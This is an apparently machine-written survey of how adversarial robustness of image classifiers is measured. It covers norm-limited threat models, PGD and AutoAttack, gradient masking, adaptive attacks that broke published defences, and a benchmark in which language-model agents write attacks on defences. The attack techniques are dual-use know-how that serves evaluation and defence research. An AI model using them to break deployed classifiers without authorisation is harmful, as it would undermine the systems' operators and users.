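# Measuring adversarial robustness across L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and distribution shifts, and comparing it with the strongest defences

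## Adversarial examples, perturbation limits and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's output on labelled pictures gets worse. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier still gives the right label when somebody alters the picture to make it fail. Accuracy under distribution shift is a separate property. A distribution shift is a difference between training data and test data, and it can occur without an attacker. Researchers measure both properties mostly to find out whether a proposed defence improves on existing models.

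An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model misclassify it. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they had chosen. The altered photographs they printed are hard to tell from the originals, and AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". On handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left about half correctly labelled. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering the same kind of attack in 2013, and dates attacks on spam filters to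 2004.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for many small changes to an input to add up to a large change in the output. The paper starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of input values. With 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the score rises by about 0.9, although no single value has moved by more than 3% of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

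### The threat model

An attacker who can replace the whole image can obtain any label, so a claim of robustness must state limits on the attacker. These limits are called the threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They argue that a defence proposed without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

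An attacker may try to make the model output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Untargeted attacks are easier.

Attackers range from black-box, who can at most send inputs to the model and see its outputs, to white-box, who know the architecture, the weights and how the defence works. Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, even though few real attackers have that much access. One reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when its whole design is public, because nobody can count on keeping a design secret. Carlini and colleagues accept small secrets, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction, provided that the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the model. The other reason is that a model that withstands an attacker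 with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the reverse is not necessarily true.

The worst case is useful to know even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one directly.

Finally, capability means the changes the attacker may make to the input. Image researchers nearly always limit the size of these changes, which they measure with a norm.

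### Norms, datasets and customary sizes

A change to an image can be written as a list of numbers, one for each input value. An input value is one colour channel of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A norm turns the list into a single number. The table gives three norms for each of two changes to an image of three grey pixels.

| Norm | Rule | Change A: 0.03, −0.04, 0 | Change B: 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
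|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Add up the sizes of all changes | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| L2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.05 | about 0.052 |
| L-infinity | Take the largest single change | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Change B is larger than change A under L1 and L2 but smaller under L-infinity. An L-infinity limit of 0.035 therefore allows an attacker to make change B but not change A, while an L2 limit of 0.051 allows change A but not change B. The limit is called the perturbation size and written ε. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of provable defences, describes the region of permitted images when an image has only two values: a diamond around the original under L1, a circle under L2 and a square under L-infinity.

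CIFAR-10 and ImageNet dominate the literature. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take them at 224 by 224 pixels. *RobustBench*, a public ranking and library of robust image classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), adopted the already customary perturbation limits of 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under L-infinity on ImageNet. It set no L2 limit for ImageNet, where researchers often use 3.0.

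Digital images usually store each value in 255 steps, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and an L2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value halfway across its range or all of them by a little over two steps each. ImageNet pictures have about 150,000 values, so an L2 limit of 3.0 spread evenly over them also allows only about two steps each, even though the limit is six times as large.

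Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity limit by the precision of the image format. They argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one step, because the format discards them. That argument does not cover limits of four or eight steps. These rest on a judgement, which Croce and colleagues state, that the true label stays the same for every ordinary image within the limit.

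### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the two bounds

Let F be a classifier and let the test set consist of n images x₁ to xₙ with true labels y₁ to yₙ. Write **1**{…} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images with the right label:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{F(x_i)=y_i\}$$

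Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change δ:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{F(x_i+\delta)=y_i\}$$

The subscript p indicates the norm. Because of the minimum, an image contributes 0 instead of 1 if even one permitted change makes the model misclassify it. Making no change is also permitted, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

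Clean accuracy can be computed by running the classifier once on each image, but nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of ordinary size. Under a limit of 8/255, even an attacker restricted to whole steps of 1/255 has 17 choices for most values (up to eight steps up or down, or no change). An image with 3,072 values therefore has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Some methods avoid checking every version, but *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one algorithm for verifying neural networks, proves that verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems have worst-case running times that grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

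An attack searches for a harmful change to an image. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but if the attack finds none, a better search might still succeed. Accuracy under attack therefore counts all the images on which the classifier is robust, plus any vulnerable ones that the attack missed, so it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. This is also true of AutoAttack, the usual standard test, which runs a fixed set of four attacks in sequence.

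Certification works from the other side. Li and colleagues describe it as a minimisation. For a given image, consider the gap between the classifier's score for the true class and its score for some other class, and ask how small an allowed change can make that gap. If the smallest possible gap is above zero for every other class, no allowed change can alter the label. Finding the smallest gap exactly is as hard as the original problem, so most certification methods compute a number that provably lies at or below it. When this cautious number is positive, the image is certainly robust; when it is negative, the image may be vulnerable or the calculation too crude to tell. Certified accuracy, the share of images with both a correct label and a proof, is therefore a lower bound. (Some methods attach a small probability of error, such as 0.1%, to each proof.)

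Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack causes errors on 35 of those 90, and a certifier proves 30 of the remaining 55 safe. Robust accuracy is then between 30% and 55%. The other 25 images that survived the attack remain undecided until someone improves the attack or the proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents its results this way, with clean, certified and AutoAttack accuracy side by side.

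The gap between the bounds is often large. According to Li and colleagues, exact certification methods do not scale to big networks, and the methods that do scale give loose bounds. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 competition in which leading methods needed up to five minutes per image to reach a verdict on at most 80% of the images, even for a small network. Certification does much better on networks trained for it. It often badly understates the robustness of other networks, which is why Croce and colleagues rank models by the upper bound alone. This choice is reasonable, but the ranking overstates a model's robustness if the attacks miss adversarial examples that exist.

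### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence trains the model on attacked images, which the training procedure generates afresh as it goes along. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

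Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and 𝔼 for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change to the image. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses the weights that make this loss lowest on average.

In each step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the procedure takes a small batch of images and randomly changes each input value by at most 8/255. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values and moves each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, bringing any value that exceeds the 8/255 limit back within it. It does this seven times, a method known as projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images with their true labels. Because the weights have changed, the next step computes new changes to the images.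 Each step takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one, since it needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights.

Repeating the attack step during training matters. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with a single large step, which cut the error rate on handwritten digits under the same one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation sizes, networks trained this way learn to handle only the narrow set of images that one-step attacks produce and have no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network must also be large enough, because very small ones trained against this stronger attack assigned every image to the same class.

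Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty, so the upper bound on its robust accuracy fell by ten points as the attack searched more thoroughly. Its accuracy was 86.0% against images that the attacker had prepared on an ordinarily trained copy, without access to the network itself, so testing only this weaker attack would have made the problem look nearly solved.

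Robust models still lose accuracy on clean (unmodified) images. *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures this loss, covers robust CIFAR-10 models with clean accuracy from 82% to 94% and robust accuracy from 27% to 64% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

### What norm limits leave out

Real attackers do not measure their changes in norms. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for an actual product or service that an attacker could harm only with indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car, but they pointed out that someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture as much as their viewers will tolerate. Norms are also a poor measure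 of how visible a change is to people. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the norms.

Evidence from the field supports this. NIST describes a study in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Mangal and colleagues add that the usual threat model is too narrow in excluding large changes that real attackers make freely, and too broad in assuming control over every input value, which real attackers often lack.

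Defenders of norm limits concede most of this. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. Resistance to small changes is therefore necessary for security, though far from sufficient. Mangal and colleagues argue that the alternatives are difficult in practice because nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person", and if a second neural network makes that decision, an attacker can fool that network as well as the classifier.

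*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness to norm-limited changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, but one with a clear measure of success that lets researchers compare methods numerically. Attacks on chatbots lack such a measure because "harmful output" has no formal definition.

The reply is partly convincing. It holds for attackers who can edit pixels freely, since small edits are among their options, but it is weaker for someone who can only put a sticker on an object in front of a camera. A norm limit is best understood as a precise test case that gives two defences the same task. A high score on it would not have stopped the phishers who used cropping tools. A higher score is also not always worth a loss of clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists imperceptible changes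 but reads ordinary stop signs less reliably. Their doubt is a good reason to check a model's clean accuracy whenever someone quotes its robust accuracy.

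## How attacks estimate robust accuracy, and why they overstate it

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the gap between them depends on how well the attack searches for adversarial examples. Most evaluations start from projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used in adversarial training, and many stronger attacks fix one of its weaknesses.

### Projected gradient descent

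PGD starts at the original image or at a random point within the perturbation limit, and then repeats four operations:

1. Compute the loss of the current image under its true label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss. This is a list with one number for each input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
3. Move a fixed distance α, the step size, in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
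4. If the result lies outside the limit, replace it with the nearest image inside. This is the projection.

The usual loss is cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class i a score zᵢ (a logit) and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss depends on the probability of the true class y:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L=-\log p_y$$

It is close to zero when the classifier is sure of the true class, and it grows as that probability falls.

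Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write steps 3 and 4 as one formula for every norm:

$$x_{k+1}=\text{Proj}\left(x_k+\alpha\, g_k\right),\qquad g_k=\arg\max_{\|v\|_p\le 1} v^{\top}\nabla L(x_k,y)$$

The direction g is the change of size one that would raise the loss most if the loss were a straight-line function near the current image. For the two common norms, the formula gives the following rules, where x is the original image and x′ the image after the step:

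| | Direction of the step | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | sign(∇L) | x + clip(x′ − x, −ε, ε) |
| L2 | ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ | x + (x′ − x) · min(1, ε / ‖x′ − x‖₂) |

The rules for choosing a step differ because L-infinity limits the change to each input value separately, while L2 limits the total length of the change across all values. Under L-infinity, moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the best step moves every value by the full amount and only the sign of the gradient matters. Under L2, moving one value leaves less length for the others, so the best step moves each value in proportion to its gradient.

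For an image with three values and the gradient (2, −1, 2), a step of size 0.03 changes the values by (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) under L-infinity and by (0.02, −0.01, 0.02) under L2. If the total change has grown to (0.04, −0.02, 0.04) and the limit is 0.03, the L-infinity projection cuts back only the entries that exceed the limit and gives (0.03, −0.02, 0.03). The L2 length of the change is 0.06, twice the limit, so the L2 projection halves every entry. In both cases, the attack then moves any image value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of that range.

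### Weak points of the standard recipe

PGD takes little compute and often works well, but it can fail badly. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two reasons: the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

The result of a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack depends heavily on the step size, and no single step size suits every model. In one set of tests, the loss stopped rising after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and such small steps did not give better results. Running PGD for a thousand iterations therefore does not necessarily make it a strong attack.

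The loss causes two problems. First, cross-entropy rises whenever the true class loses probability, but an attack succeeds only when another class overtakes it. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two altered copies of one image at a limit of 8/255. On the first copy, the classifier gave the true class a probability of 30% and the next most likely class 20%, so the attack failed, with a loss of 1.20. On the second, the true class had 35% and a wrong class 57%, so the attack succeeded, although the loss was only 1.06. An attack that only maximises the loss would keep the first copy, and the image would count as robust.

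The other problem is the scale of the classifier's scores. Multiplying them all by a large constant doesn't change the predicted labels, but it pushes the probability of the top class towards 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

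### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each new defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that it was still RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026.

The first attack is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss (APGD-CE). It runs for 100 iterations and starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. At eight checkpoints, after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. After each halving, it restarts from the best image found so far. The long first stretch explores the permitted region, and the shorter later stretches refine the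 best image.

The second attack is Auto-PGD with a loss that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here π₁ and π₃ stand for the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the true class has the highest, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand doesn't change the loss, which becomes positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the true one. AutoAttack uses a targeted version (APGD-T), which has a slightly different denominator and aims in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. The targeted version gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models for colour photographs, in one case by more than 12 percentage points.

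The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, whereas the first two search for any such change within the limit. At each step, it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves the image towards it. The image counts as broken if the smallest change found is no larger than ε.

The last attack, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. It tries random changes to the image and keeps those that move the scores towards a misclassification, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks, but a defence cannot stop it by making gradients uninformative.

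AutoAttack runs the four in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. This saves time and gives the worst case for each image. If δ with indices a and i is the change that attack a found for image i, the result is:

$$\text{accuracy under all attacks}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\,\mathbf{1}\{F(x_i+\delta_{a,i})=y_i\}$$

An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Robust accuracy measured this way can be lower than accuracy under the strongest single attack, because attacks of similar strength often succeed on different images. Liu and colleagues ran PGD and an older attack by Carlini and Wagner on the same adversarially trained network. Each attack succeeded on about 56% of the images. Both succeeded on 54.7%, and at least one succeeded on 58.1%.

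### How far AutoAttack lowered published claims

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of them. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts. Reported L2 accuracies fell less than many of the L-infinity ones. The drop was less than four points for five CIFAR-10 models trained for L2 and 6.8 points for one ImageNet model.

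The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models, from Mądry and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, Atzmon and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in percent at an L-infinity limit of about 8/255.

| Model | Clean | Claimed | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8 | 58.6 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 |
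| Atzmon | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient-based attacks give estimates within half a point of each other. On each of the other three models, at least one attack fails almost completely or overestimates robust accuracy by tens of points, and which attack does so varies by model. These errors were large enough to reverse rankings. Wang and Zhang's model seemed to beat Mądry's by more than 11 points, but under AutoAttack it was almost 15 points behind.

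### Gradient masking and the checks for it

In gradient masking, a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The defence may round its inputs, so that small changes have no effect and the gradient is zero. It may add random noise, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time, or make the loss so jagged that the gradient at one point doesn't predict the loss a short distance away. Masking can also happen by accident, for example when the model's scores are badly scaled.

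Researchers look for it with four checks:

- *More iterations.* A longer attack should do at least as much damage. If accuracy rises with more iterations, the gradients are misleading; if it is still falling at the end, the attack has stopped too early.
- *Larger perturbation sizes.* Accuracy should fall steadily towards zero. At an L-infinity limit of 0.5 the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so a classifier that still does better than guessing has defeated the attack and not the attacker. Liu and colleagues recorded a healthy pattern on an adversarially trained network, where the success rate of PGD rose from 32% at 4/255 to 99% at 24/255.
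- *Random restarts.* The attack runs several times from different starting points, and one success is enough to break an image. A large drop in accuracy means that single runs often get stuck.
- *Query-only attacks.* An attacker who can use gradients has more information than one who cannot, and should do better. If Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, the gradients are probably at fault.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies several of these checks to its own defence. Accuracy fell as the number of attack iterations or the perturbation size increased, and Square Attack was the weakest attack in AutoAttack, as it should be.

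The model by Xiao and colleagues fails the checks. It uses an activation function called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept and so change the prediction abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the designers meant this function to mask gradients. Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The better of the two Auto-PGD attacks lowered this to 32.3%, while FAB broke no images and left accuracy at its clean value of 79.3%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.4%. AutoAttack, which counts every image that any of the four attacks broke, gave 18.5%.

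Croce and colleagues took Square Attack's success as a warning and reran it with 30 random restarts instead of one, which lowered accuracy to 7.4%. All of these figures are upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, which may be even lower than 7.4%. After this case, Croce and colleagues added a flag to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. The flag warns that the result may be unreliable and that the model needs an attack designed for it.

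The same caution seems warranted for a recent defence. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that, as its title indicates, interferes with the attacker's gradients. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, one of its networks had 10.7% accuracy after the gradient-based attacks and 8.9% after Square Attack. If these figures are cumulative, as they appear to be, Square Attack lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, about nine times the threshold for the flag.

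Masking can also arise in a method that nobody designed for it. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, lowers the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and its attacked copy. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They compared two runs that differed only in the random seed:

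| | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Someone who chose between these networks by their accuracy under ten-step PGD would pick the one that is about half as robust. With the same settings, seven out of ten runs showed masking, which Li and colleagues defined as a gap of at least eight points between the accuracies under PGD and Square Attack. All ten runs showed it with a smaller weight on the penalty, and none did with a larger weight. AutoAttack exposes the masking but may still overstate robust accuracy. In the unstable run, accuracy was lower under Square Attack than under each of the gradient attacks by almost seven points or more, so the true figure could well be below 10.4%, as it was for the model of Xiao and colleagues.

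Li and colleagues also recommend a direct measure of masking, the first-order stationary condition:

$$\text{FOSC}(x_k)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left\langle x+\delta-x_k,\;\nabla L(x_k)\right\rangle$$

It estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved from the point where it stopped, xₖ, to the best permitted point. A value near zero means the attack has converged. In the unstable runs, the value jumped during training while accuracy under PGD barely changed, so it is a useful warning sign when a full AutoAttack run after every round of training is impractical.

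An evaluation can pass the checks and still overstate robustness. On the model by Wang and Zhang, Square Attack left 64.2% accuracy and the gradient-based Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss left 59.1%. The gradient attack was stronger, as it should be, and the result agreed with the published claim. Yet both figures were about twice AutoAttack's 29.4%. A different loss, aimed at particular wrong classes, exposed the error.

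The error can also be small when a check fails. Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine models that Croce and Hein tested on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One of these models had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96% and the best gradient attack gave 94.88%, so the gradient attack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

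### Adaptive attacks

The more reliable remedy is an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. Hardly any defence papers included one in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. To test whether this had improved the defences, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen newer ones, chosen from leading machine-learning conferences to cover a range of ideas. They reduced the accuracy of every defence to well below what had been claimed, and most added no robustness over a baseline model.

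Nearly all the original papers included adaptive attacks, but many reused one that had broken an earlier defence, without regard to what the new defence required. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than those in the papers and used only known tools. The table shows how many of the thirteen cases illustrate each approach; most involve more than one.

| Approach | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, or a close approximation of it, including any processing of the input | 7 |
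| Find the one or two components on which the defence depends, and attack those | 6 |
| Change the objective, for example by aiming at one wrong class | 6 |
| Replace a loss that can be high even when the attack fails | 5 |
| Change the search method, or run it for longer | 5 |
| Use a strong attack when combining the defence with adversarial training | 3 |

Two of the tools deal with masked gradients. If part of a defence has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces that part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If that part cleans noise from the input, the gradient can often be computed as if the cleaning step did nothing. If a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. A third tool targets defences designed to detect adversarial examples. The attacker takes an ordinary image from another class and alters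 the input until the network's internal values match those of that image, so there is little left for the detector to pick up.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This is compatible with the use of AutoAttack that Croce and Hein recommend, which is only as the minimum test for any new defence. A fixed test is repeatable and doesn't rely on designers to attack their own defence vigorously. But designers know the test in advance and can fit their defence to it, even without meaning to. A high AutoAttack score is therefore much better evidence of robustness for a model trained in a familiar way than for one with an unusual mechanism.

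### Which models RobustBench excludes

Croce and colleagues dealt with this weakness by restricting what may enter their ranking. RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier:

- *Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero,* for example because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks have nothing to work with, query-only attacks are less effective, and a smooth approximation has to be designed for each case.
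- *Classifiers with a random component.* The same image may get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition. Averaging gradients often works but is not always enough. This rule also covers diffusion purification, which adds random noise to an image and removes it again before classification.
- *Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every input.* Computing a gradient through all the steps of that calculation is very difficult or very expensive.

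Croce and colleagues argue that such features usually make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Croce and Hein had found evidence of this for randomness. In all nine of their tests of randomised defences, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than ten points in seven of them. One model's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.9% on images prepared against a closely related model, without averaging gradients.

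RobustBench's rules exclude some kinds of defence even when they are good, so a defence's absence from the ranking is not evidence against it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias and promise to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models. They preferred a narrower list with trustworthy figures, which seems right for a ranking.

New entries also need a public paper and must share their trained weights so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. Entries without weights may appear temporarily, marked as unverified. If another attack beats AutoAttack on a listed model, the organisers show the lower robust accuracy beside the standard figure.

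### Where the standard test still overstates robustness

Other attacks have found few errors that AutoAttack missed in ordinary adversarially trained models. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues show, an additional attack aimed at many wrong classes lowered accuracy by a further 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points.

Shortcuts in running the test can cause larger errors than that. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and cuts the iterations from 100 to 40, and its figures are about half a point above those on RobustBench. Its models can still be compared with each other because they were all tested the same way, but their figures should not be compared with figures from the full test. Small samples also add uncertainty. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which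 gives a 95% margin of error of about three points either way when accuracy is near 50%.

Much recent work tries to match AutoAttack with a single, faster attack. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, note that AutoAttack can take longer to run than the model took to train. Most of the new attacks change the loss. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) starts from the margin loss, which is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the true class. One of these terms can have a much larger gradient than the other and steer the search in a poor direction, so the method attacks each term in turn before attacking the whole margin. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review by a single researcher, reports that this method beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Xie and colleagues kept the procedure but computed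 the margin from probabilities instead of scores, and found their version stronger than other individual attacks on leading RobustBench models.

Liu and colleagues' SDM attack first lowers the probability of the true class, then lowers those of the weaker rival classes so that the strongest rival can overtake the true class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it succeeded on 4.2 percentage points more images than Auto-PGD, averaged over four kinds of adversarial training. Under an L2 limit of 1.0, the gain was 5.4 points, averaged over three datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and above, Auto-PGD was slightly better. SDM only roughly equals AutoAttack as a whole, which includes Auto-PGD and other attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise reports an attack with a new objective that matches AutoAttack without multiple restarts. Agreement between several independent methods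 is some reassurance that little remains to be found, at least for models of this kind. However, Liu and colleagues found that SDM and AutoAttack together are stronger than either alone, so the standard test still misses some vulnerable images.

The bounds are looser in less studied threat models. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) considers attackers who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The usual test for this threat model is an ensemble of attacks similar to AutoAttack. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, one new attack broke 455 images that the ensemble had missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that the new attack had missed. Neither the ensemble nor the new attack came close to the worst case alone, so a careful evaluation would run both.

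Unusual defences still need adaptive attacks, which take an expert's time, though AI agents may change that. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write attacks on defences. The model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that produces adversarial examples within the permitted limit. The defence counts as broken if accuracy falls below half its clean value. The test has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that other researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. By July 2025, a group of agents together had broken 37% of the real ones and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named, broke 30% of the real ones.

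An earlier version, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), records where the agents got stuck. The strongest agent at the time got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and successfully attacked 11. Old software was one obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated programming library. Masked gradients were another. When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a way round it. A successful attack in this test does not prove that the original defence is broken, because the benchmark may have used a simplified version or poor settings.

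Each attempt cost about 50 cents to four dollars. These results come from early to mid-2025 models, so they probably understate what current agents can do. Even at the 2025 success rates, an agent's attack is cheap enough to run on every new defence alongside AutoAttack.

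## What a result for one norm and one perturbation size says about others

Even a perfect attack would give robust accuracy for only one norm and one perturbation size. A model's score of 50% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 does not determine its score at an L-infinity limit of 12/255 or an L2 limit of 0.5. Geometry gives some guarantees about other norms and sizes, but they are weak at the usual sizes, so researchers have to measure robust accuracy separately for each.

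### Converting between norms

Let δ be a change to an image with d input values. Its two norms always satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

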